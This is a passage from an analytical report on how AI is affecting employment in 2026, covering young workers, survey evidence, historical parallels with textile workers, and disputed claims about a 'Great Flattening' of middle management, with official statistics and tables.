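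Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, much as farmers first bred fewer horses. Base pay has hardly adjusted. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at the codified knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice and harder to write down.

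Critics have offered several other explanations. Fortune (2026), in a June article, lists excessive hiring by technology firms during the pandemic, the effects of remote work, and higher interest rates, which Google economists blamed. Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo attributes young people's difficulties to a market in which firms neither hire nor fire much. Such a market would hurt beginners in particular, because they don't yet have jobs.

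Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer some of this well. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and exposure to interest rates. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the end of a hiring boom does not fully explain the later fall. A general hiring freeze also does not obviously explain why the losses depend on how people use AI in each occupation.

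*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists other problems with the evidence. The gap shrinks when the researchers adjust for education, which could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI affects graduates most because it can do what they learned at university. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT was released. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs, than in national surveys. After the researchers improved their data, the estimates that adjust for changes at each firm became more sensitive to the choice of method.

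It is fairly clear that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind in these firms. AI is a plausible cause, especially because the results differ by type of AI use, but the study does not show how much of the gap it caused. The researchers call their findings descriptive rather than causal.

### Studies that find little effect

Recent graduates should be among the first to suffer if AI is replacing beginners. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to measure their unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They compared those months with earlier summers because graduates' unemployment is always higher in summer, when many start looking for work. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree.

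They found no jump in unemployment and no significant rise relative to either group. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who wanted a job but were not looking for one, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

This result is compatible with the Stanford study. A graduate who wanted to write software but took a job in a hospital office would count as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but might be missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data. Similarly, telephone operator jobs collapsed while young women as a group kept working. A household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a small rise in their unemployment.

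Businesses report that AI has had very little effect on their staffing. The Census Bureau has asked them twice how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 2.8 per cent reported an increase and 2.6 per cent a decrease in the winter of 2023–24. Two years later the figures were 2.3 and 2.0 per cent, and 95.7 per cent reported no change.

Those answers deserve some caution. In the first survey, about 5 per cent of businesses were using AI, but slightly more than that reported an effect, so some were probably guessing. The figures also give a corner shop the same weight as a company with 10,000 employees, although Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar for firms of different sizes. And a manager who leaves a junior post unfilled may not see that as an effect of AI.

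Workers' own reports are similar. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 3 per cent, or fewer than 40 people, said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). The sampling error is about one percentage point either way. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, who commissioned the survey and calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that the figure was so low. But the survey misses jobs that employers never advertised, and the Stanford data suggest that these account for most of the change.

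### Has cheaper output created jobs?

Under the demand rule, employment grows when the price elasticity of demand is above 1, provided that extra output needs extra people. Testing the rule on AI requires knowing how far AI has cut a product's price and how much more of it customers then bought. The main employment studies count workers but measure neither prices nor sales, so they give only indirect evidence.

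SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, tracked employment by age in customer service and software development from 2021 to 2026. In both occupations, the number of young workers fell noticeably, while the number of older workers held fairly steady or grew.

If AI had made every programmer more productive and demand for software had not grown, firms should have needed fewer programmers of all ages. The stable numbers of older programmers suggest that demand grew, that AI mainly does junior programmers' tasks, or both. Demand for software could well be elastic, since many small firms have work they would automate if programming were cheap enough. But if AI can also write the extra software, higher demand won't necessarily lead firms to hire more junior programmers.

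Customer service looks less promising. Few people would contact their bank more often just because each call cost the bank less to answer. Banks might offer longer opening hours or better help, but customers probably want only so much help. Automated customer service is therefore more like wheat than the early Model T.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predict that over the next three years AI will raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. If firms passed the whole productivity gain on as lower prices, and lower prices caused all of the extra sales, the price elasticity of demand would be about 0.6 (0.8 divided by 1.4). If they passed on only half of the gain, it would be about 1.1. The forecasts are therefore consistent with demand that responds weakly to lower prices, but also with firms keeping much of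 the gain as profit.

The predicted changes are small. Executives expect a fall in employment of 0.7 per cent over three years, which is much slower than the decline of farming in the 1920s. Employees expect AI to raise employment at their own firms by 0.5 per cent. Neither group has much experience to go on, since most firms have seen no effect so far. Executives who expect AI to keep improving slowly could be badly wrong.

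### Where displaced people might go

AI has already created some new work. About 6 per cent of workers in the YouGov survey had taken a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data or checking that AI systems comply with the law, and about 9 per cent believed that AI had helped them get promoted. New jobs in the survey outnumbered lost ones by two to one. But the figures do not show whether the people who lost jobs got the new ones, and only about 75 people in the sample had a new kind of job.

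Investment in AI also creates jobs that have little to do with using it. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American manufacturers added 13,000 jobs that month, helped by heavy investment in AI, and that construction added 8,000. Building roads for cars created jobs in a similar way, but drivers still needed mechanics and petrol after the roads were finished. A completed data centre employs far fewer people than its construction did.

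The harder problem is that AI may be able to learn the new tasks. When cars created the job of mechanic, no machine could do the work, and people had decades to build careers in it. Schneider and Vipond give the example of people who spent time and money on short programming courses in the 2010s and whose skills generative AI may make redundant.

AI is most likely to take over new tasks that people can describe in writing. For example, checking an AI system's output against written rules is new work, but another AI system may be able to do it. New tasks that depend on physical skill, personal trust or legal responsibility should stay with people longer. Nobody has yet measured how long AI-era tasks stay with people before AI takes them over, which would be the most direct test of whether reinstatement still works.

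Generative AI may also reduce training. If tacit knowledge protects experienced workers, somebody has to employ new workers while they acquire it. A firm that gives junior tasks to AI saves money but may have nobody to promote in ten years. Each firm has a reason to leave the training to its competitors, since trained workers can change employers. Craft apprenticeships had the same problem, but it mattered much less to Ford because most of its jobs needed little training.

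The quality of the new jobs matters as well. Schneider and Vipond cite research by David Autor and co-authors finding that many of the new jobs of recent decades are badly paid, with poor conditions and little protection. They also note that retraining programmes have had relatively little success. Many people who lose their jobs can therefore end up worse off even if the economy replaces every lost job.

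### The American economy in late 2026

National figures do not look like mass technological unemployment. The unemployment rate fell from 4.1 per cent in October 2026 to 4.0 per cent in November. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, a tiny change in an economy of this size, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Monthly figures are also unreliable. In early November the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put October's gain at 165,000 jobs, and a month later the Bureau cut its total for September and October by 78,000.

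The low unemployment rate is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out people who aren't looking for work. Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year. If all those million people had been looking for work, the rate would be about 4.6 per cent, which is still low. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labour force, so AI may not be the cause.

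Pay is a more worrying sign. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 per cent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks job growth has stalled because almost everyone who wants a job has one, but Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union sees a weak market with little hiring and little firing. The pay figures fit Long's view better, because wages should have risen faster than prices if employers were competing for scarce workers.

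Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas thinks the economy is settling into a pattern in which jobs grow slowly and productivity accounts for more of the growth in output. If output per hour is rising while hourly pay falls behind prices, workers are probably getting a smaller share of national income, unless benefits and bonuses make up the difference. In the task framework, that would happen if displacement outpaced reinstatement. It could also happen if firms raised their profit margins, or if energy or imported goods became more expensive.

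The Economist's early signs of an AI jobs crisis include stagnant wages, which are now visible, and heavy job losses across many industries, which are not. Of the industries Rainey lists, leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs in November (31,000), and AI is unlikely to have caused those losses.

### What historians disagree about

People who use history to judge AI often disagree about which facts matter. Mokyr and colleagues emphasise how often earlier fears proved wrong. The economist David Ricardo concluded in 1821 that replacing labour with machinery could be very harmful to workers. In 1935 the American labour economist Ewan Clague expected machines to keep displacing people faster than employers could reabsorb them. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval a union leader's prediction that within thirty years, or by 2025, as little as 2 per cent of the world's labour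 force could produce everything people wanted.

Mokyr and colleagues explain why past predictions failed. They argue that nineteenth-century machines could do only a limited number of things, so factories still needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products then created whole new industries, and a weaver's child could become an engineer or a telegraph operator. They acknowledge that AI may remove the limit on what machines can do, and call it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different". Their explanation is more useful than the record of failed predictions because it shows when that record would stop being a good guide. Several years of falling demand for labour across the whole economy, outside a recession, would count heavily against their optimism, as would large new industries that hired hardly anyone.

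Schneider and Vipond think this kind of history overlooks too many job losses. Britain has no national unemployment statistics for the Industrial Revolution, and they argue that this gap led many historians to assume that few people lost their jobs for long. But Vipond found that mechanisation eliminated about 150,000 jobs in nineteenth-century British bootmaking. It also created about 142,000, but the bootmakers who lost their jobs did not move into the new ones.

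Much of the dispute is about what counts as technological unemployment, so both sides can be right about the same industry. Mokyr and colleagues mostly mean a rise in the national unemployment rate, and by that definition the bootmaking industry's net loss of 8,000 jobs hardly matters. Schneider and Vipond mostly mean people losing their work to machines without finding other work, which might include as many as 150,000 bootmakers.

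They agree more than one might expect about the quality of work. Mokyr and colleagues write that the problem with early factories was bad work rather than too little of it. Schneider and Vipond want researchers to measure job quality systematically, including how much control workers had and how hard they had to work. Their case for closer study would be weaker if tracing individuals usually showed that displaced workers soon found jobs as good as their old ones. The histories of telephone operators and bootmakers suggest otherwise, but historians have traced few occupations this way, and the ones they chose may be unusually bad cases.

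In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use handloom weavers as their main example to warn that higher productivity does not automatically raise wages. Machine-spun yarn at first made more work for these weavers, because it was cheap and still had to be woven by hand. Then power looms took over the weaving, and the weavers' earnings collapsed while the cotton industry kept growing. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers share in the gains when technology creates new tasks for them and when they have enough power to bargain for higher pay.

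The weavers also show that early benefits to workers are weak evidence of how a technology will affect them later. A study of weaving in the 1790s would have found that textile machines complemented weavers, just as Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that AI complements some experienced workers today. Mokyr and colleagues reply that the change was largely over within a generation, which is fairly quick for an economy but could be a weaver's whole career. The strongest evidence against Acemoglu and Johnson would be a period in which machines mainly replaced people, unions and other forms of bargaining were weak, and ordinary wages still rose quickly. Britain's early industrialisation does not fit, because by one estimate that Mokyr and colleagues cite, real wages rose by less than 30 per cent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s, or under 0.4 per cent a year.

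Hand spinners get much less attention than weavers, although there were far more of them. Spinning employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, according to Schneider, and most spinners were women working at home. Machines then eliminated the occupation, and the loss of work lasted at least into the 1830s. Jane Humphries and Schneider argue that this pushed hundreds of thousands of women out of paid work and helped create the family in which only the husband earned a wage. The earlier historian J. H. Clapham claimed that other rural work replaced spinning, but Schneider and Vipond point out that he offered no evidence. Household budgets or parish records showing that most former spinners soon earned similar amounts from other work would support Clapham over Humphries and Schneider.

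If the spinners are the right comparison for AI, the unemployment rate could be a poor measure of job loss. A woman who stopped spinning and found no other paid work might never have looked for a job in the modern sense, so today's surveys would count her as outside the labour force, not unemployed. A similar loss in 2026 would appear first as fewer people working or looking for work, particularly in places and age groups that had depended on occupations exposed to AI.

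## Middle managers' jobs, vacancies and layoffs, 2019 to 2026

Many recent reports describe middle managers as a shrinking group, and some call the trend "the Great Flattening". Employers advertised about 42 per cent fewer middle-management jobs in late 2025 than in April 2022, according to figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported by Quartz. American public companies cut their middle managers by about 6 per cent after the end of 2021, according to figures from another data company, Live Data Technologies, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks*. Goldman's *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies* (2026) cites a worldwide survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry in which 41 per cent of employees said their company had trimmed layers of management in the previous year.

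Yet the US government counted about 2.2 million more people in management occupations in the summer of 2026 than in 2019. These figures can all be right because they measure different things and include different people.

| Source | What it measures | Who counts as a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Government household survey | People in work | Anyone whose main job is in a management occupation, including chief executives and farmers |
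| Government employer survey | Jobs on payrolls | The same occupations, without the self-employed and most farms |
| Live Data Technologies | People employed by public companies | Middle managers, as the data company classifies them |
| Revelio Labs | Advertised vacancies | Middle managers, as the data company classifies them |
| Korn Ferry | Employees who noticed a cut in management | Whatever the employee had in mind |
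| Company announcements | Posts a company has cut or plans to cut | Whatever the company chooses |

Like the older censuses, neither government survey counts middle managers separately, but both can show whether managers as a whole are becoming fewer.

### What the household survey shows

The table's figures come from a monthly government survey of households about the work people do. They are yearly averages, except for 2026, which covers only the third quarter. The wider group also includes business and financial specialists, such as accountants and personnel staff.

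| Year | Management occupations (millions) | Share of all employed people | Wider group's share | Full-time employees in management (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18.99 | 12.1% | 17.1% | 13.95 |
| 2020 | – | – | 18.4% | 13.52 |
| 2021 | – | – | 18.3% | 13.94 |
| 2022 | – | – | 18.5% | 14.91 |
| 2023 | 20.91 | 13.0% | 19.0% | 15.76 |
| 2024 | 20.66 | 12.8% | 19.0% | 15.54 |
| 2025 | 20.88 | 12.8% | 19.0% | 15.59 |
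| 2026 (July to September) | 21.23 | 13.0% | 19.2% | – |

The number of people in management occupations rose by 10 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while total employment rose by less than 4 per cent. Among the years shown, the number of managers fell only in 2024, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by occupation, sex, and age* recorded about 250,000 fewer than in 2023. Most of that loss had reversed by 2025.

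The latest figures show no collapse either. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*, the number of managers rose by 285,000 between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while total employment fell by about 690,000. A sample survey can't measure a 1 per cent change in one occupation very precisely, and the Bureau revises its population estimates every January, so it is safer to conclude that there was no large fall than that the number of managers grew.

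Comparisons with 2019 also need care, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted a new list of occupations in 2020. Total employment fell by nearly 10 million that year, but the wider group the Bureau counts still grew slightly. Some of that growth may come from jobs being reclassified. Office staff were also much more likely than waiters or shop assistants to keep their jobs in the pandemic, which would raise managers' share of employment even if the number of managers stayed the same.

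The last column avoids most of these problems from 2021 onward. It comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time*, which leaves out self-employed people and part-timers. The number of full-time employees in management rose by 13 per cent between 2021 and 2023, then fell by about 1 per cent over the next two years.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026) put unemployment in the wider group of managers and business specialists at 2.6 per cent in March 2026, up from 2.3 per cent a year earlier. About 97,000 more of them were looking for work, while the number employed stayed at 31.1 million. The rate for all workers rose less, from 4.2 to 4.3 per cent, but managers and business specialists were still far less likely than other workers to be unemployed.

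Head offices have also been shrinking slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Management of Companies and Enterprises* shows a fall in each of the first four months of 2026, from 2.622 million jobs in December 2025 to 2.612 million in April, a loss of 0.4 per cent. The series is a poor guide to managers' jobs because it counts everyone who works in a head office, including receptionists and accountants, and leaves out managers based in a company's factories and shops.

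### Why employers report far fewer managers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on a separate survey of jobs on employers' payrolls, counted 11.1 million management jobs in May 2025, or 7.2 per cent of the total. The household survey found nearly 21 million managers that year.

The self-employed account for part of the gap, as in earlier decades. The household survey counted 962,000 farmers and ranchers and 1.6 million chief executives as managers in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*. The 2025 employer survey counted about 6,500 farm managers and 204,000 chief executives. It leaves out most farms and the owners of unincorporated businesses.

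That can't be the whole explanation, because the household survey counted 15.6 million full-time managers who were employees in 2025. The rest probably comes from job titles, since an "account manager" may supervise nobody and the employer may report that person as a sales representative.

The two surveys agree better on the recent trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 10.97 million management jobs in May 2024, and the number rose by 1.5 per cent over the following year, compared with 0.8 per cent for all jobs. The bureau's 2019 and 2025 totals aren't comparable, because it introduced a new method of estimation in 2021. Its *May 2019 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* gives a total of 8.05 million, which would imply a rise of 38 per cent in six years, compared with 10 per cent in the household survey.

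The employer survey would also be slow to reveal a sudden cut. Its May 2025 figures combine answers from six survey rounds, the oldest from November 2022. For employers that did not answer or were not in the sample, the Bureau estimates the mix of jobs from similar employers that responded. If a company removed a layer of managers in early 2025, its mix of jobs could therefore still be estimated from answers other firms gave two years before. The household survey doesn't have this delay, which makes its steady count more persuasive.

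One detail of the employer survey fits the claim that management is shrinking. The number of general and operations managers, who coordinate the daily running of a business or site, fell by 81,000, or 2.3 per cent, between May 2024 and May 2025. The number of specialist managers rose over the same year.

| Type of manager | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations | 3,584,420 | 3,503,020 | −2.3% |
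| Computer and information systems | 645,970 | 670,570 | +3.8% |
| Financial | 818,620 | 841,710 | +2.8% |
| Human resources | 215,520 | 220,660 | +2.4% |
| Medical and health services | 565,840 | 597,080 | +5.5% |
| Construction | 348,330 | 380,360 | +9.2% |

General managers are probably the closest match in these tables to the coordinators whom the 1958 forecasters expected computers to replace. But one small fall in a survey that combines three years of answers is weak evidence. Some employers may also have simply given the same people more specialised titles, so the figure is worth checking again in the next release.

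None of these totals include first-line supervisors, who direct front-line staff. Government statisticians group them with the people they supervise, so a shop's floor supervisor counts as a sales worker. In 2019 the household survey found 3.2 million supervisors in retail, 1.3 million in offices and 1.2 million in other sales work. There were about 7.7 million across all service, sales and office jobs. Adding them would have raised that year's count of managers from 19 million to nearly 27 million.

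Office supervisors may be more exposed than the managers above them, because the workforce they supervise is shrinking. The number of office and administrative workers fell about 8 per cent, from 17.8 million in 2019 to 16.4 million in 2025, though the new list of occupations may account for some of the fall. A team of clerks that shrinks from twelve people to six may not need its own supervisor, even if machines can't do any of the supervisor's job.

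### What a fall in vacancies means

The most widely quoted figure about middle managers is a 42 per cent fall in vacancies, reported by Revelio. AEEN's *The trend towards delayering to gain agility has left middle management* dates the figure to October 2025 and cites it, along with company announcements, as evidence of a "systemic transformation across all sectors". The figure cannot support that conclusion, because vacancies measure how many managers companies want to add or replace, not how many they have.

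Suppose a company has 1,000 managers, of whom 15 per cent leave each year, and wants to employ 10 per cent more. It has to fill 250 posts. Once it has 1,100 managers it stops expanding, and in the weaker job market only 13 per cent of them leave, so it has to fill 143 posts. Its vacancies have fallen by 43 per cent without any layoffs.

The official figures closely resemble this example. The number of full-time employees in management rose by 7 per cent in 2022 and 6 per cent in 2023, then barely changed. People also became less willing to leave their jobs. KPMG reported that 1.8 per cent of American workers quit in October 2025, the lowest monthly rate since April 2020. Slower hiring and fewer resignations could together explain most of the drop in vacancies.

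Middle-management vacancies peaked in April 2022, so every later month shows a fall when compared with it. Vacancies fell at other levels too. The Wealth Advisor, using Revelio's data, reports that during one slowdown in white-collar hiring, vacancies fell by 14 per cent for entry-level jobs, 43 per cent for middle managers and 57 per cent for senior leaders. If companies had been targeting middle managers, senior vacancies should have fallen by less than theirs. Vacancies for most other roles then rebounded, but those for middle managers did not.

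The job site Indeed shows a smaller and more recent decline. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that middle-level vacancies were 6.7 per cent lower in May 2026 than in January 2025, almost the same as the 6.3 per cent fall at entry level. Senior vacancies rose by 13.5 per cent. But Indeed sorts adverts by the duties and training they mention, and its middle level includes experienced staff who manage nobody as well as managers of day-to-day operations. That level makes up 40 per cent of all vacancies, too large a share to consist only of management jobs. Indeed also classes some managers responsible for strategy as senior.

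Indeed's figures show a more striking shift at technology firms. Between 2019 and 2025, middle-level jobs' share of the industry's vacancies fell by 7.7 percentage points, while the senior share rose by 9 points. The entry-level share, which had little room to fall, lost only about one point. Many of the senior vacancies are presumably for expert engineers, so a larger senior share does not necessarily mean more openings for managers.

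Revelio Labs' *AI is increasing the value of leadership* (2026) reports that adverts listing leadership skills, such as coordinating work and mentoring, fell by 8 per cent over a year in which other adverts fell by 20 per cent. Among middle-management adverts, the share listing leadership skills rose by 3.2 percentage points, more than at any other level. Employers are advertising for fewer middle managers than in 2022 but seem to expect more from those they hire.

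Revelio calculates that jobs asking for leadership now offer about 40 per cent more pay than other jobs at the same level, up from almost nothing in mid-2023. Few skills become so much more valuable in under three years, so it seems more likely that the mix of employers and occupations asking for leadership has changed. The number of adverts is better evidence that demand for these skills has held up than the pay premium is.

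### Fewer managers at public companies, and larger teams

Live Data's figures are harder to reconcile with the official count because both count people in jobs. The company analysed more than 20 million white-collar workers and found that public companies had about 6 per cent fewer middle managers and nearly 5 per cent fewer senior executives than at the end of 2021. From 2021 to 2024, roughly the same period, the government's count of full-time employees in management rose by 11 per cent.

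Suppose, for illustration, that public companies employ a third of the country's managers. If they cut their managers by 6 per cent, the number everywhere else would have to rise by about 20 per cent for the total to grow by 11 per cent. Hospitals, builders and private firms have certainly been adding managers, but 20 per cent in three years would be a large increase. Differences in definition probably explain some of the gap. Live Data's 6 per cent covers only middle managers, while the government's total includes restaurant managers and heads of nursery schools.

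A manager can lose a management post and stay employed. Becker's Hospital Review notes that some former supervisors moved into non-supervisory roles, often against their wishes. Live Data would no longer count such a person as a middle manager, but the person might still tell a government interviewer that they were a manager.

Moving managers into other roles also widens the span of control of those who remain. A department might have ten managers, five with ten reports each and five with two, for an average of six. The company turns the five with small teams into ordinary staff and divides all the staff among the remaining managers. The department still employs 70 people, but each manager now has 13 reports. The average span has more than doubled and the number of managers has halved, though no one has been dismissed. A wider span can be a heavy burden on the remaining managers, but it doesn't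 measure job loss.

If spans had widened like this across the economy, the number of other workers for each manager should have risen. In the household survey it fell, from 7.3 in 2019 to 6.7 in the third quarter of 2026. In the employer survey it was about 13 and hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. These ratios aren't true spans, because many people in management occupations supervise nobody and many supervisors are in other occupations. But they make it unlikely that the typical American employer now has far fewer managers for its size.

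Korn Ferry's survey of 15,000 professionals seems to show a much broader change, but it doesn't measure how deep the cuts went. An employee whose company removed one regional vice-president could truthfully answer yes. If 41 per cent of people worked for companies that had each cut 3 per cent of their managers, the total number of managers would fall by only about 1.2 per cent. Big companies also weigh heavily in such a survey, because many people can report the same reorganisation at a firm with 100,000 staff.

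### What the companies said

Amazon, Google and Meta appear in most accounts of the Great Flattening. All three companies said they wanted fewer layers of management, but their explanations otherwise had little in common.

Meta began cutting management layers before generative AI was in wide business use. In March 2023 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced about 10,000 job cuts as part of a "year of efficiency", and said the company would remove several layers of management and ask many managers to return to non-managerial work. The technology industry had hired heavily during the pandemic, and Meta's sales had recently fallen. Goldman lists Meta, along with Citigroup, CrowdStrike and GitLab, among the companies whose restructuring in 2026 has fuelled debate about AI.

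In December 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company had cut 10 per cent of its managerial roles. *Management Jobs Are Disappearing As Companies Push For Cost Cuts* (Ascott, 2024) describes this as part of an effort to save money. The figure refers to roles, so it doesn't show how many people left the company.

Amazon announced in late October 2025 that it would cut 14,000 corporate jobs, only some of them held by managers. AEEN treats this as a prime example of AI replacing managers' coordinating work faster than it replaces warehouse work. Amazon's announcement mentioned AI as a reason to be leaner, but within days its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts were not really about money, or about AI yet. He blamed years of rapid growth, which had left the company with too many people and layers.

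AEEN contrasts those cuts with leaked Amazon documents about a plan to avoid hiring 600,000 warehouse workers by 2033. Because this compares jobs already cut with jobs that might never exist, it doesn't show which kind of work machines are taking over faster. If the plan succeeds, it will affect far more people than the cuts did.

The internet services company Cloudflare, which made the boldest claim for AI, cut about a fifth of its staff in 2026 while reporting record revenue. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the vast majority of those laid off were "measurers", which he said included middle managers and finance, legal and auditing staff. He said the company was keeping engineers and sales staff and had a record number of vacancies in areas that drive growth.

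Cloudflare had record revenue, so it was probably not short of customers, and its choice of whom to dismiss fits the idea that software can now do much of the reporting and checking. But Prince was explaining his own company's layoffs, and investors tend to prefer hearing that a company is ahead in AI to hearing that it hired too many people. His explanation will be more credible if Cloudflare manages for several years without hiring others to do the same work.

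Large layoff announcements are also a poor guide to the whole country because they cluster where technology firms are concentrated. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025) found that vacancies at the end of October 2025 were 17 per cent below their February 2020 level in California and 24 per cent below it in Washington state, where Amazon and Microsoft are based. KPMG pointed out that total American layoffs remained historically low in October despite the prominent news stories. Layoffs did rise slightly, and hotels and restaurants accounted for much of the increase.

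### Pandemic hiring, interest rates, cost cutting and AI

AI did not start the fall in vacancies, because advertisements for middle managers peaked in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT. The fall was part of a general slowdown. Companies had expanded quickly after the lockdowns, and in 2022 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates sharply, which made growth more expensive to finance. Learning News reports that Revelio linked the worldwide decline in vacancies since 2022 to tighter monetary policy and weaker consumer demand in North America and much of Europe.

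Pandemic hiring is the best explanation for the first two years of cuts. Employers added about 1.8 million full-time managers between 2021 and 2023, so many companies had more of them than their later sales could justify. This fits what Zuckerberg and Jassy said, as well as the official count, which levelled off well above its 2019 level. It explains the 2026 cuts less well, because companies had by then had three years to correct their over-hiring.

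Higher interest rates should have hurt all kinds of hiring, and at first they seem to have done so. But they don't easily explain why senior vacancies on Indeed have risen since the start of 2025 while mid-level and entry-level vacancies have fallen. Indeed mentions remote work and the end of the hiring boom as other possible reasons for weak entry-level demand. Remote work might reduce demand for beginners, who need someone nearby to learn from, but it is less clear why it would reduce demand for experienced mid-level staff.

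Cost cutting can be a motive alongside any of the other causes. A company under pressure from investors may remove managers because they are expensive and production doesn't stop the next day without them. As in the 1980s and 1990s, that can make a company flatter without making its managers' work unnecessary. Ben Hardy of London Business School told Quartz that the idea of removing all middle managers was "nonsense", because someone has to coordinate the parts of an organisation and employees like to report to a person. He added that AI had sometimes been disappointing, since tasks that look simple often aren't.

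AI has become a more plausible cause over time. Systems that can carry out long tasks can now collect progress reports, schedule work and pass on information without a person asking. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told Goldman that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to coordinate people, and that software can now handle this work. Even if he is right, saving a third of each manager's week would not eliminate a third of managers' jobs unless companies also combined teams. Managers could instead spend the time on the coaching and planning they say they neglect.

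The recent pattern on Indeed could mean that AI is reducing demand for routine coordination and raising demand for expert judgment, or that cautious employers prefer people who need no training. Vacancy figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show which employers use AI or what they use it for. Studies that compare firms before and after they adopt AI are better suited to that question.

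I think pandemic hiring and interest rates were the main causes of the cuts from 2022 to 2024, and that AI has played a growing but still unmeasured part since 2025. AI could have removed tens of thousands of management jobs, since a loss of that size would barely show in official data that count 21 million of them, but the data make it very unlikely that AI has removed millions.

### Gartner's forecast for 2026

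In October 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. With 2026 nearly over, the forecast looks badly wrong, at least for the United States.

Too few organisations use AI intensively enough for Gartner to be right. Only about a quarter of American businesses use it at all, so four out of five of those users would have had to remove more than half of their middle managers. Businesses with at least 250 employees are a fairer test, because many small businesses have no middle managers. About 41 per cent of these larger businesses used AI, so roughly half of those users would have had to make such cuts. Yet only 2 per cent of businesses told the Census Bureau last winter that AI had reduced their staff.

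The employment figures support the same conclusion. If Gartner's prediction had come true, and the fifth of organisations it covered employed a fifth of all middle managers, the country would have lost more than a tenth of them. That would be about 700,000 jobs if a third of the people in management occupations are middle managers. The household survey instead found more managers in the summer of 2026 than in 2024. To hide a loss of that size, other kinds of manager would have had to add well over a million jobs in less than two years.

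Korn Ferry's 41 per cent is twice the share that Gartner predicted, but it doesn't confirm the forecast, because it counts employees who said their companies had trimmed management for any reason and by any amount. In June 2026, Goldman still called the Great Flattening "far from mainstream" and noted that the biggest changes were at companies with advanced digital systems. Even Google, whose systems are about as advanced as any company's, reported cutting a tenth of its managerial roles, far less than half.

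## What AI does to management inside firms, 2018 to 2026

The national count of managers can hold steady while AI changes what they do and how many people they supervise. Researchers look for these changes by comparing firms that adopted a technology with similar firms that did not, or that adopted it later. The comparison is difficult because firms choose whether and when to adopt.

### Which of a manager's tasks AI can do

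A middle manager's work includes reporting, scheduling, passing on information, solving problems, hiring, judging performance and taking responsibility for results. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study of 1,820 listed American companies, gives evidence on which of these tasks employers expect AI to take over. It counts the job adverts that mention each organising skill in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. The table shows how these counts changed at companies highly exposed to generative AI, relative to less exposed ones.

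| Skill mentioned in adverts | Change |
|---|---|
| Monitoring performance | −23.2% |
| Dividing projects into tasks | −23.0% |
| Sharing information through documents and dashboards | −21.4% |
| Coordinating people's work | −21.3% |
| Handling operational problems | −19.0% |
| Sharing information in real time | −18.5% |
| Settling conflicts | No clear change |
| Hiring, and matching people to tasks | No clear change |
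| Designing rewards | No clear change |

The order of the list is more believable than the size of the falls. Few companies could have reorganised around ChatGPT within a year, so the adverts mostly reflect what employers expected. The exposed companies may also have had other reasons to hire less after the pandemic. When the researchers adjusted for each company's total number of adverts, the falls in coordination and in dividing up projects held up best.

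Some firms already use software for these tasks. The project-management program Jira can turn a plain description of a goal into a list of smaller tasks. AI agents can also handle progress reports and scheduling, but Goldman reports that many firms lack the systems to automate this on a large scale. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) covers a survey in which workers were seventeen times more likely to put an obvious question to an AI agent than to their manager. Obvious questions are quick to answer, though, so this may save managers less time than one might expect.

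Some employers have partly automated how they judge workers' performance. *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020) reports that a system in Amazon's warehouses tracks each worker's output and recommends warnings and dismissals when workers miss their targets. This is easiest where output can be counted. It is harder for lawyers or architects, because the number of documents or designs they produce would reveal little about how well they work.

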